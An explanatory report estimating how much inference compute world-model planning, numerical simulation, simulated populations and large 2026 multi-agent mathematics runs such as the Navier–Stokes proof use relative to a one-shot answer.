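AlphaZero's search needed the rules of the game to work out each next position. Its successor, MuZero, learned a substitute for the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero's three networks. The first converts the board or screen into a set of numbers called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. The third estimates, from a hidden state, which moves look promising and how well the game will go. Monte Carlo tree search then runs entirely on hidden states, which don't have to resemble the real board as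 long as they lead to the right predictions.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules. It ran 800 simulations per move, each adding one predicted position to its search tree. The network's published dimensions imply about 1.4 × 10^10 FLOP per position on a full-size Go board, so a move took about 10^13 FLOP, a tenth of the compute for a one-shot answer.

More search improved MuZero's play in Go, where it matched AlphaZero's perfect model even with 10 seconds per move, about 100 times as long as in training. In Atari games, the gains were much smaller and levelled off at around 100 simulations, which Schrittwieser and colleagues tentatively attributed to a less accurate model.

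More recent world models predict what a robot's camera will see. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) compared two of them on the same robot arm. Nvidia's Cosmos generates the future video, while V-JEPA 2-AC predicts only a compact representation of it. Both planned with the cross-entropy method, which samples some actions, predicts the result of each, keeps the ones that end closest to a picture of the goal, and samples new actions near those. Each plan looked one step ahead and used 10 rounds of sampling on a single graphics card.

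| | Cosmos | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates per round | 80 | 800 |
| Time per action | 4 minutes | 16 seconds |
| Time per candidate | 0.3 seconds | 0.002 seconds |
| Success at reaching | 80% | 100% |
| Success at grasping a cup / a box | 0% / 20% | 60% / 20% |
| Success at moving a cup / a box | 0% / 0% | 80% / 50% |

Each percentage comes from only ten trials, but the difference in moving objects is large. Moving an object took up to 18 actions, or 72 minutes of planning with Cosmos. If the card sustained 10^14 FLOP/s, which is a generous assumption, that planning used about 4,000 times as much compute as the one-shot baseline. Cosmos never succeeded at this task, while V-JEPA 2-AC used less than 300 times the baseline compute.

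Planning has since become much faster. *Fast-JEPA* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2026) reports an average success rate of 96.5% on four simple simulated control tasks, planning for 10.88 milliseconds at a time. An earlier world model, LeWM, took 730 milliseconds and succeeded 82% of the time. Fast-JEPA starts its search from a plan proposed by a trained network, and it predicts the end of each candidate plan without simulating the steps in between. A plan of H steps therefore needs one prediction per candidate instead of H.

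The proposed plan contributed more to the planner's success than search did. In a separate comparison, the planner succeeded 93.8% of the time with the proposal alone, 68.2% with search alone, and 96.3% with both.

Planners that generate video remain slow. *World Action Planner* (2026) reports that predicting 20 frames takes 17 seconds on an A100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip, and that a local search over actions takes two to three minutes. At 10^14 FLOP/s, three minutes is 180 times the baseline. Jain, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer*, cut the time for one standard prediction from 14.65 seconds with an earlier model to 4.78 seconds. Using their model to choose among a robot policy's proposed actions raised success on a real arm by 14%.

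### What more simulated futures buy

Several experiments varied the amount of simulation while keeping the model fixed. *World-in-World* (2025) varied how many possible futures an agent generated as it moved around a simulated building to identify a partly hidden object. *World-Value-Action Model* (2026) gave a planner for simulated robot tasks more rounds to refine each plan. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) gave a planner six times more compute for rollouts of the same length.

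| Experiment | Increase in simulation | Success | Points per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| *World-in-World* | 3 to 11 futures per episode | 53.4% to 61.0% | 14 |
| *World-Value-Action Model* | 0.9 to 7.9 seconds per plan | 70% to 82% | 13 |
| Alrasheed and colleagues | 6 times more compute, 30-step rollouts | 47% to 52% | 6 |

These gains are similar to or somewhat larger than those from extra language-model samples, but none of the experiments increases compute as much as tenfold. Some already show a limit. In *World-Value-Action Model*, success was slightly lower with 12.5 seconds per plan (80%) than with 7.9 seconds. In *World-in-World*, even the best world model raised success at handling objects only from 44.5% to 46.5%.

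A robot also has to finish planning before its situation changes. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a version of their tasks in which the goal or the surroundings change during planning. Fast-JEPA succeeded 74% of the time, while LeWM, which needed over 50 times longer per plan, succeeded less than 2% of the time. The two models differ in more than speed, but a late plan can be useless however much compute went into it. This limit doesn't apply to a planner that works offline, such as one designing the layout of a factory.

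### Small errors grow over long rollouts

A world model usually feeds each prediction back in as the input for the next, so its errors build on one another. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives a bound. Let ε be the largest error in one step, and let L be the most by which a step can multiply an existing error. After H steps, the error can reach roughly

ε × (L^H − 1) / (L − 1)

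If L is 1.1 and each step adds an error of 0.1%, the total error can reach 1.6% after 10 steps and 116% after 50. Halving the error added per step lets a rollout run only about seven steps longer before it reaches the same total. If that halving takes ten times more compute, each tenfold increase in compute adds about seven useful steps. These figures describe a worst case. When L is below 1, old errors shrink with each step.

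Running more rollouts averages out chance but not the model's systematic errors, which every rollout shares. Comparing more candidate plans can even lead to a worse choice, because the winner may be one that the model overrates, as with learned judges. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) found that MuZero's predictions got worse the further ahead it looked, especially in Atari games. Its search compensated for many of these errors, but very large search trees could still make it play worse.

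Extra compute can help if it makes each step more accurate. *Nano World Models* (2026) generated 50-frame videos of a shooting game and found that more refinement of each frame consistently reduced the accumulated error. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews several other remedies, such as regularly correcting the simulation with real observations, and concludes that none eliminates the problem.

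Better one-step predictions don't reliably produce better plans. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) tested three versions of a world model on a simulated navigation task. The two with the most accurate one-step predictions did worse than random actions when the goal was far away.

Alrasheed and colleagues studied what limits planning in simulated robot tasks. Their world model looked five steps ahead and could reliably recognise good actions only for goals five to ten steps away, but the tasks took 16 to 53 steps. Making the model's predictor 81 times larger improved its predictions but didn't extend this range. They then replaced the world model with the real simulator, whose predictions are perfect. Success still fell from 92% to 41% when the goal moved from five to 20 steps away.

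So prediction error wasn't the main problem in that test. The planner chose the actions that brought the robot closest to the goal within five steps, but a robot sometimes has to move away from the goal first, for instance to position its gripper. Looking 30 steps ahead raised success on the full tasks from 30% to 47% with the same total compute. Giving the original five-step planner nearby intermediate goals raised success to 76%, although these goals came from an expert demonstration that a robot wouldn't normally have.

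In *RoboJEPA* (2026), robots reached their targets more often as training compute grew. This is compatible with the seemingly opposite result from Alrasheed and colleagues, because *RoboJEPA* scaled up whole models, whereas they enlarged only one component and kept the image-processing part fixed. Neither result supports running the same short simulation a million times.

### Five halvings of a grid make a million

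In numerical simulators, compute grows more predictably with detail. A typical fluid simulator divides space into cells and time into steps, then calculates how neighbouring cells affect each other. Halving the grid spacing in three dimensions doubles the number of cells in each direction, so the total number of cells rises by a factor of 2^3 = 8. The time step usually has to halve as well, because many solvers become unstable if the flow crosses too much of a cell in one step. Total compute therefore rises by a factor of 8 × 2 = 16.

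Halving the grid spacing five times multiplies the required compute by 16^5, or about 1.05 million. A millionfold increase in compute therefore allows a grid only 32 times finer, and a thousandfold increase allows one less than six times finer.

The factor of 16 doesn't always apply. Zhang, Marwah and colleagues (2026) note in *Breakeven complexity* that for some solvers stability hardly depends on the time step, so halving the spacing takes only eight times as much compute. Diffusion can impose a stricter limit on the time step. In simple solvers, halving the spacing then requires cutting the time step to a quarter, which multiplies the compute by 32.

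For example, an engineer's agent might compare 100 designs on a grid of 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 cells. Each run would have 10,000 time steps and take 1,000 operations per cell at each step.

| Grid spacing | FLOP per run | FLOP for 100 designs | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10^16 | 10^18 | 10,000 |
| Half | 1.6 × 10^17 | 1.6 × 10^19 | 160,000 |
| Quarter | 2.6 × 10^18 | 2.6 × 10^20 | 2.6 million |

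Token counts leave out almost all of this computation, and even the FLOP figures are only a rough guide to hardware needs. Zhang, Marwah and colleagues measure running time because numerical solvers spend much of it moving data, which a count of operations doesn't include. Some simulators also run on ordinary processors, so using them more wouldn't necessarily increase demand for Nvidia's chips.

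A finer grid is worth the extra compute only if it changes the agent's decision. On three standard equations, Zhang, Marwah and colleagues could greatly reduce the solver's compute with little loss of accuracy. On flows past several obstacles, the error rose sharply when they made the solver only 10% faster. An agent would have good reason to use a fine grid for the obstacle flows, but not for the three standard equations.

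### When a surrogate repays its training

A surrogate is a trained model that imitates a slower simulator at lower cost. It could remove much of the demand for numerical simulation, but someone first has to run the simulator to produce training data, and then train the model. Zhang, Marwah and colleagues calculate how many runs it takes to recover that investment:

break-even runs = cost of data and training / (cost of a solver run − cost of a surrogate run)

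A surrogate usually makes larger errors than a high-quality simulation, so a fair comparison is with the conventional simulation that uses the least compute while being at least as accurate as the surrogate. If that simulation uses less compute than running the surrogate, the surrogate never makes up for the compute used to build it. This happened with some of the eight models tested.

On the simple equations, surrogates could need hundreds of thousands of runs to save as much time as their preparation took. One of these simulations took an average of 0.0435 seconds at full quality, so even a surrogate that ran instantly would need about 184,000 runs to make up for 8,000 seconds of preparation. On the obstacle flows, where each simulation took about 1,000 times longer, most surrogates made up for their preparation time after a few thousand runs. Surrogates also needed fewer runs when the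 simulations had more dimensions, covered longer periods or involved more complex flow, because the solver's computation grew much faster than the surrogate's.

Zhang, Marwah and colleagues treat pretraining of the general-purpose models among the eight as shared across many uses, and these figures leave it out. They also didn't test the models on problems unlike the training data, and a search for unusual designs is likely to produce such problems.

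A search with a million runs is well past either break-even point. Suppose a surrogate breaks even after 3,000 runs and each of its runs uses 1% of the compute of a solver run. Preparing the surrogate then takes as much compute as 2,970 solver runs, and running it a million times takes as much as 10,000. The total is about 1/77 of the compute needed for a million solver runs. The engineer would still want to check the best designs with the real solver.

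Surrogates therefore reduce the largest compute multipliers from repeated simulation. They help less with a single enormous run, because no later runs can make up for the compute spent on training.

### Simulated people

Simulating a population can require a million times the compute of a one-shot answer more easily than robot planning can, because each simulated person needs a language model. Suppose a simulated person reads 2,000 tokens about their character and recent events, then writes a 100-token decision. On the baseline model, that takes 4.2 × 10^14 FLOP, or 4.2 times as much compute as a one-shot answer.

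| Simulation | Decisions | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Poll of 240 people, one question each | 240 | 1,000 |
| Town of 1,000 people, 24 decisions each | 24,000 | 100,000 |
| The same town under 10 policies, 10 runs each | 2.4 million | 10 million |

At Fable 5.2's list prices without caching, each decision costs two cents, so the poll costs about $5 and the last simulation $48,000. A smaller model would cost much less.

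The benefit of simulating a larger population is harder to estimate. If the agents answered independently, a yes-or-no poll of 10,000 would have a margin of error of about 1 percentage point, and a poll of a million about 0.1. But if the underlying model makes a policy look 8 points more popular than it is, both polls will be off by about 8 points. Agents that run on the same model are likely to share such a bias. If they also talk to each other, one agent's unrealistic reply becomes another's input, and the errors can compound as they do in a world model. Finding the bias requires data from real people, which more inference can't supply.

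An organisation's software is easier to simulate than its staff, because predictions can be checked against the real system. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that work in shared systems such as a company's files and customer records. An agent can't try 16 plans in the real system, since a deletion in one would affect the others. In the paper's method, a language model instead predicts what the system would return after each action, and it can look up real records without changing them.

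The tests covered customer service, everyday apps and office work. With one simulated plan, agents completed 48% of tasks on average. With the best of 16, they completed 67%, a gain of about 16 points per tenfold increase in the number of plans. With a simpler simulator, which had to predict everything from a single prompt, the completion rate rose from 13% to only 23%, less than half the rate the better simulator achieved with one plan.

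Letting the simulator make up to four predictions for each step and combine them also improved results. With 16 plans, four predictions per step and up to seven model calls per prediction (six lookups and an answer), one step could require about 450 calls. If each call used as much compute as a one-shot answer, a 20-step task would take around 9,000 times the baseline compute.

The compute required depends heavily on how the system manages the text it reads. When Li and colleagues kept every lookup in one long history instead of giving each prediction a separate context, token use rose about ninefold. That increase would bring the same task to around 80,000 times the baseline with no additional predictions.

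### Which kind could produce Huang's factors?

Numerical simulation is the most plausible of the three. Engineers already know how to use a finer grid, and halving the grid spacing twice can raise the compute for an ordinary design study from 10,000 times the baseline to over a million times. Simulated populations could use as much compute, but that would be hard to justify until someone had shown that larger populations predict real behaviour better.

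Robot planning with world models falls further short of a millionfold increase. The planner that Alrasheed and colleagues tested has a predictor of under 4 million parameters. If it compares 500 candidates at each of 100 decisions, looking five steps ahead, it uses only two or three times the compute of a one-shot answer, not counting the network that processes the images. A planner that used a video generator as slow as Cosmos to compare 800 candidates at each of 100 decisions, looking 30 steps ahead, would use about 700,000 times the baseline and take eight days on the same graphics card. But V-JEPA 2-AC did better than Cosmos on most of the robot tasks with far less compute, so there is little reason to build that planner.

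The world-model planners described here are research systems, tested on benchmarks or in laboratories. The closest thing in general use is an agent that can run code, since it can start a numerical simulation and use the result in its next step. The language model decides what to simulate, but a separate program runs the simulation, so whether that compute counts towards a "reasoning model" depends on how the term is defined.

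## Has any system already used a million times more compute on one task?

At least one project has gone far past a millionfold increase. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving the Navier–Stokes problem, 260 million times the length of a 500-token answer. Two or three other projects probably passed a million too, though their figures are less complete. The best-documented projects on that scale are teams of language-model agents doing mathematics, although numerical simulation may be the simplest route in theory.

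| Project | Output tokens | Agents | Time | Cost | Multiple of a 500-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes (OpenAI) | 130 billion | about 10,000 | 88 hours | "millions of dollars" | 260 million |
| Cryptography search (Anthropic) | *2.5 billion* | – | – | $100,000 | *5 million* |
| Euler equations (OpenAI) | *0.7 billion* | nearly 100 | 50 hours | – | *1.5 million* |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude) | *0.5 billion or more* | – | about 6 weeks | – | *1 million or more* |
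| Ten open problems, each (OpenAI) | *40 million* | – | – | under $2,000 | *80,000* |
| Zeta-function bound (Anthropic) | 31 million | about 60 | 1.5 days for the main session | *$1,200* | 62,000 |

Italics mark rough estimates, and a dash marks a missing figure. The last column counts output tokens only.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million from the Clay Mathematics Institute, is to determine whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can speed up without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's agents proved that it can. In their example, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest, and a vortex forms that spirals inwards, stretching and speeding up until the equations fail.

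OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the run. The company had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems, and decided to try the new model on all the open ones, along with a few other important problems and some easier ones. They ran the model as many agents, which could execute code and read a stored copy of the internet. The agents worked in groups of various sizes and could message others in their group.

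OpenAI gave different groups different versions of each problem. Versions A and B of the Navier–Stokes problem ask for a proof that the fluid's motion stays smooth, while C and D ask for a case in which it breaks down. Some groups got A and B and others got C and D, so OpenAI pursued both possible answers at once. The final proof established both C and D.

One of the easier problems involved the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth out motion. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to prove that such a fluid can break down even with no outside force. This surprised the researchers, who concluded that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising of the big problems. They then moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution to work from. Partway through, they switched the agents to a further-trained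 version of the model when it became available.

The researchers also encouraged the groups to try different approaches. That makes it less likely that thousands of agents will follow the same bad idea, but a group can miss a useful step that another group has already found. So the researchers later used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect the best insights from each group, and sent out new prompts based on them. The group that found the proof had received such guidance. It ran about 10,000 agents at once and finished on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started.

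The agents sent 2.7 million messages, or one for every 48,000 tokens they wrote. Unless the messages were very long, most of the output was the agents' own reasoning, code and drafts.

The reported numbers are reasonably consistent. If 10,000 agents wrote equal shares of the 130 billion tokens, each wrote 13 million, or 41 per second for 88 hours. Many agents probably joined only after the Euler result. If that 50-hour run began on the first day and all 10,000 agents worked only for the remaining 38 hours, each would have written about 95 tokens per second, close to the rate Huang quoted for a single user of Nvidia's older chips. A single agent writing 100 tokens per second would have needed 41 years to write all 130 billion.

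OpenAI gives no token count for the Euler run. At 41 tokens per second each, 100 agents would write about 740 million tokens in 50 hours, or 1.5 million times the baseline. At 95 tokens per second, they would write 3.4 million times the baseline. So the smaller run probably also exceeded a million times the baseline.

### How far off could 260 million be?

The token ratio equals the compute ratio only if OpenAI's model uses as much compute per token as the baseline model and reading takes no compute. On those assumptions, the run used 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP. Binder estimates that solving Navier–Stokes would take 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 6.5 billion times the baseline.

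Binder's estimate is equivalent to 5 × 10^12 FLOP per output token, 25 times the baseline model's figure. Some of that difference could come from a larger model, and more could come from input, since the agents had to read papers, code output and one another's messages. If the model had only 40 billion active parameters, generating the output would take about 100 million times the baseline compute. A fair range is therefore 100 million to 10 billion times the baseline.

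None of this changes the main result. Generating the output alone would take less than a million times the baseline compute only if the model had fewer than 400 million active parameters, about a hundredth of what DeepSeek's R1 uses.

The choice of baseline matters more. The Navier–Stokes run produced 2.6 million times as many tokens as a 50,000-token reasoning answer, and about 2.3 million times as many as a single o3 attempt on ARC-AGI. But o3's higher setting used 57 million tokens on each puzzle, and the run produced only about 2,300 times as many. A millionfold increase over the most compute-intensive work of early 2025 would be some 57 trillion tokens, over 400 times what OpenAI used for the run.

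The multiplier also leaves out the compute used to train the model. Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un'Ai?* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate of nearly 10^27 operations for training GPT-6 Astra. That is roughly 1,500 times Binder's figure for the Navier–Stokes run.

### From $2.7 million to over $40 million

OpenAI executives told reporters that solving the problem cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck puts the computational cost at several million dollars. Outside estimates differ by a factor of about 15.

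| Basis | Total | Per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Binder's estimate | $2.7 million | $21 |
| GPT-6 Astra's public price | $6.5 million | $50 |
| AINews headline | over $40 million | over $300 |

The middle figure comes from a calculation in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). OpenAI's agents used about 300 billion output tokens across every problem they tried, which would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. They used 130 billion of those tokens on Navier–Stokes, which would cost $6.5 million. But the agents ran on a more capable model that OpenAI hadn't released, and Willison cautions that outsiders don't know what it costs to run.

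Binder's dollar figures seem to reflect hardware costs more than list prices. They all work out to about $4 per 10^18 FLOP, or about $410 for the 10^20 FLOP that a million one-shot answers take. That is between the earlier estimates of $260 and $790 for renting an H100 to do the same work, which would explain why the estimate from Astra's list price is higher.

The highest estimate, $40 million, is the hardest to assess because it comes from a headline that doesn't include the calculation. The headline is from the newsletter AINews and is reproduced in AInauten's *OpenAI reports Navier-Stokes singularity find in 88 hours using Astra-next*. Input tokens could explain the figure. At Fable 5.2's prices, 130 billion output tokens cost $5.2 million, and the total reaches $40 million if the agents read about 33 uncached tokens for each one they write. That is possible for agents that keep opening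 papers and program output, although caching would make repeated reading much cheaper. The executives' "millions" fits either of the two lower estimates better.

### A month earlier, 31 million tokens

Other results in the summer of 2026 took far less compute. The zeros of the zeta function are the inputs at which it equals zero, and the Riemann hypothesis states that all the zeros that matter for the distribution of primes lie on one vertical line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of them, and in August an unreleased version of Claude raised that minimum to 67.2%.

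Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician, had asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. When Sumner asked it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents. They ran 2,400 shell commands, wrote hundreds of Python scripts, refereed each other's work and compared their ideas with known zeros in thousands of numerical checks. Anthropic reports that the two sessions took 31 million output tokens, about 4,200 times fewer than Navier–Stokes took. At Fable 5.2's price, they would cost around $1,200.

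In that run, Claude was asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and failed. Anthropic said it didn't expect the new techniques to lead to a proof. The improved bound was a by-product, so it's awkward to treat 31 million tokens as the amount needed for a planned result.

OpenAI released ten results at the start of August. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, reports that an internal version of Astra solved problems whose main result had not improved for at least a decade. OpenAI put the cost of each result at less than $2,000, using the token prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. At Astra's later price of $50 per million output tokens, $2,000 buys 40 million tokens, or 80,000 times the baseline. A lower price would buy more tokens, but the price would have to be $4 per million or less for any of the ten to reach a million times the baseline.

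The cryptography search was much larger. A few days before OpenAI's release, Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model had found weaknesses in a search that used $100,000 worth of tokens. Anthropic prompted the model to skip "low hanging fruit" and look for hard findings. At $40 per million output tokens, $100,000 buys 2.5 billion tokens, or 5 million times the baseline. The multiple would fall below a million only if Anthropic spent more than $200 per million output tokens, including the cost of input. But the search found more than one weakness, so it may be fairer to count it as several tasks, each with a smaller budget.

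### The Riemann proof has no published compute figure

Alpöge hasn't disclosed how much compute went into the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The letter announcing the proof, quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), explains how the ideas developed and credits Claude with far outpacing Alpöge near the end. Its timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) complains that Alpöge says almost nothing about the computing resources involved.

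Grey Enlightenment reports that the proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, plus an unpublished draft of over 250,000 pages. Assuming 20 tokens per line and 500 per page, writing all of that once would take roughly 470 million tokens, 950,000 times the baseline. Rewritten passages, abandoned approaches and the reasoning behind each step would add to this, probably by a lot. However, a script may have generated some of the Lean code, in which case the model wrote fewer tokens.

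The blogger guesses that the proof took at least 1,000 times the computation of their own recent mathematics project, which cost $1,300 in subscriptions and extra usage. At the same prices, that would be at least $1.3 million, but the multiple is only a guess and subscription fees are a poor measure of how much compute a user receives. So the Riemann proof very likely belongs with the millionfold cases, but nobody outside Anthropic can say whether it used more or less compute than Navier–Stokes.

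### Nine solved problems and one outlier

Binder's estimates are the closest thing to a survey. The nine solved problems covered earlier took a mean of 270,000 times the baseline compute, and the most demanding took 800,000 times, still short of a million. Binder reasonably lists Navier–Stokes separately as an outlier. It used about 24,000 times the mean of the other nine, and including it would raise the average to 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is not close to the compute used for any of the ten.

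The method counts only the inference spent on a problem and excludes training, on the grounds that developers train these models mainly for coding and other commercial work. Binder calls the results highly uncertain because they rest on proxies. They also cover a small and possibly unusual group of problems. By Binder's count, 32 of the 100 most-studied open problems in mathematics were solved in the six months to December 2026, so the nine cases with data can't represent them all. Labs may also be more willing to publish figures for runs that seem to have used little compute.

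The highest of the nine is only 20% below a million, and with errors this large, at least one of them may have reached it. The gap between the nine and Navier–Stokes is much more certain, because it would still be very large after a tenfold error in either direction.

Part of any such multiplier comes from the length of the task. In an earlier post, Binder found that when AI systems can do a task, they typically use about 3 × 10^12 FLOP for each second a person would need. Binder takes the effort behind one research paper, 0.37 years of full-time work, as a rough minimum for solving one of these problems. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 2.7 million seconds, or 8 × 10^18 FLOP at the typical rate. This is already 80,000 times the baseline, without any unusual method. The mean for the nine problems is only about three times higher than this estimate.

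At the same rate, however, the 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP used on Navier–Stokes would correspond to about 30,000 person-years of work. Either the problem was extraordinarily hard or the agents did a lot of redundant work, and the published figures don't show which.

### Search, simulation or just many agents?

The Navier–Stokes run isn't clearly either the search or the simulation that Huang forecast. It involved trying many approaches and moving resources towards the promising ones, which is search in a broad sense, but OpenAI doesn't describe a search tree or a method for scoring unfinished proofs. People also made some of the most important choices, including which problem to favour and when to pool the groups' results. The zeta-function run looks a little more like search because Claude generated and discarded hundreds of ideas, but it also has no published rule for choosing among them.

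There is even less sign of simulation. OpenAI's agents could run code, so some of them may have simulated fluids, but the company calls the final proof analytical. The dominant approach in this field has been to find a likely breakdown by simulation and then prove it by bounding the computer's errors. Quanta Magazine traces this approach to 2013, when Thomas Hou and Guo Luo found one by simulating a fluid in a cylinder. But OpenAI's agents relied heavily on work by Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba, who combined an infinite sequence of well-behaved solutions into one that breaks down, without any computer calculation.

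The large runs all used parallel agents. In Anthropic's eleven-day formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem in August, a team of Claude agents also wrote and checked statements in parallel. These runs show that a developer can now apply a million times more compute to a single problem and get a correct answer, which is a large part of what Huang predicted. Whether using as much compute on the search trees or physical simulators discussed earlier would be worthwhile remains unshown.

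### Would a smaller budget have been enough?

Nobody has shown that Navier–Stokes needed 130 billion tokens. OpenAI has reported no comparison run with 1,000 agents, or with 10,000 that didn't share insights. It also changed several things during the run, giving the agents a better model, the Euler solution and a digest of one another's progress. Any of these might have mattered more than the number of agents. We also can't tell from a single success whether a tenth of the tokens would usually have been enough or whether the run got lucky.

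The agents also built on earlier work. Martínez-Zoroa and Córdoba had already proved that a fluid without viscosity can break down under an external force, but that force wasn't smooth enough for the prize problem. The agents still had to make the force smooth and add viscosity while keeping the breakdown. The rumour helped too, if only by suggesting that the time was right to try. An amount of compute that is enough once the main strategy exists may achieve nothing a few years earlier.

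Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, were taking a similar approach with far less automation. They had worked for almost a year, with extensive help from Claude and Codex, before a breakthrough on 15 August. A week later they had a proof, checked in Lean, that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force. They also say they have an unverified proof for an easier version of Navier–Stokes. People guiding ordinary AI tools had therefore come fairly close, though no one can know how long the last step would have taken them.

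Labs also rarely report what they spent on failures. Willison points out that OpenAI didn't reveal how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on before it announced its ten results. If it solved one problem in ten, each solution cost closer to $20,000 and used closer to 800,000 times the baseline compute, rather than 80,000 times.

The Navier–Stokes announcement is unusual because it includes a total for everything the agents tried. About 170 billion of the 300 billion tokens went to other problems, and OpenAI reported no solution to any of the other Millennium problems. If it had divided those tokens evenly among ten problems, each would have received 34 million times the baseline of a short answer. OpenAI cut some of this work short when it moved agents to Navier–Stokes, so more time might have led to solutions. But using tens of millions of times the baseline evidently doesn't guarantee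 a result, even with the same model and tools used on Navier–Stokes.

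## Could ordinary tasks grow by the same factor, and could the world supply it?

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run was a single project. For the compute used by a typical task to grow a millionfold, everyday questions and coding jobs would have to use that much too, and someone would have to build the chips to run them all. Since the first chatbots, typical use has grown only by factors of tens for a single request and thousands for a long session with an agent.

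### What a request uses in 2026

Much of the growth has been in the text that models read. A chat reply is still a few hundred tokens long, and in Epoch AI's small test a reasoning model wrote about 1,400 tokens for an everyday question. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. The average request had about 6,000 tokens of input and 800 of output, and the average for agentic coding was around 25,000 tokens of input. OpenRouter attracts a lot of developers, so an ordinary ChatGPT message is probably shorter.

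Heavy users' requests are longer still. Employees of SemiAnalysis, the research firm that tracks chip rental prices, recorded over 8,000 of their own sessions with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026, *AgentX*). The sessions included 3.4 million requests and 610 billion tokens and cost more than $3 million, or about 425 requests, 76 million tokens and $375 per session. In the published sample, the median request had 142,000 tokens of input and only 444 of output.

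The inputs are so long because an agent sends the whole conversation again with each request, including the files it has opened and the results of its commands. Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, compared with 1.4 trillion for people, and that most of the agents' tokens were text they had already read. A cache avoids most of the work of processing this text again. In the SemiAnalysis sessions, it could supply over 95% of the input.

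| | Tokens read | Tokens written | Multiplier, no cache | Multiplier, 95% of input cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot baseline | not counted | 500 | 1 | 1 |
| Average OpenRouter request | 6,000 | 800 | 14 | 2 |
| Agentic coding request | 25,000 | 1,000 (assumed) | 52 | 5 |
| Median SemiAnalysis request | 142,000 | 444 | 285 | 15 |
| Average SemiAnalysis session | 76 million, nearly all read | about 0.2 million | 150,000 | 8,000 |

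These multipliers assume the baseline model and leave out attention, which adds a lot of computation at such lengths. Even so, 8,000 is between the factors of 1,000 and 10,000 that Huang gave for agents in the spring of 2026. His figures look reasonable for a heavy user's whole session but much too high for a single request.

OpenAI's own staff use even more. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 of inference a day at public prices, and the 90th percentile more than $7,000. At GPT-6 Astra's price of $50 per million output tokens, a 500-token answer costs 2.5 cents, so $600 would buy 24,000 such answers and $7,000 would buy 280,000. Each amount covers a full day's work, though, which may include many separate tasks.

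The median OpenAI researcher used coding agents only modestly in January, but use has grown quickly since, as Epoch AI's Luke Emberson describes in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. At that rate, usage would double twenty times, or grow about a millionfold, in under two years. But ten more doublings would take the median researcher's bill to over $600,000 a day, so growth will have to slow long before usage reaches a millionfold increase.

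### How much work does an ordinary task contain?

Binder's estimate of 3 × 10^12 FLOP per second of human time gives a rough idea of how much typical compute use could grow as people give models longer tasks.

| Time a person would need | FLOP | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1.8 × 10^14 | 2 |
| 1 hour | 1.1 × 10^16 | 110 |
| 8 hours | 9 × 10^16 | 900 |
| 27 hours | 2.9 × 10^17 | 2,900 |
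| 1 working year (2,000 hours) | 2 × 10^19 | 200,000 |
| 4.6 working years | 10^20 | 1 million |

An agent that does a full day's work for someone therefore uses hundreds of times the baseline. At this rate, an ordinary request would have to involve more than four years of work to reach a million times the baseline.

Models can't yet do jobs that long reliably. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures their "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, mostly in software. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and is doubling about every 3.6 months. Epoch AI had already found a 40% acceleration in October 2024, around when reasoning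 models appeared.

If that pace continued, the horizon would reach 4.6 working years after 8.4 more doublings, around the middle of 2029. This extrapolates to tasks more than 300 times longer than any that models have reached in METR's tests, and a 50% success rate would be poor for a job that large. Still, the trend suggests that ability may stop being the main obstacle within a few years, though people would also need a regular supply of multi-year jobs to give the models.

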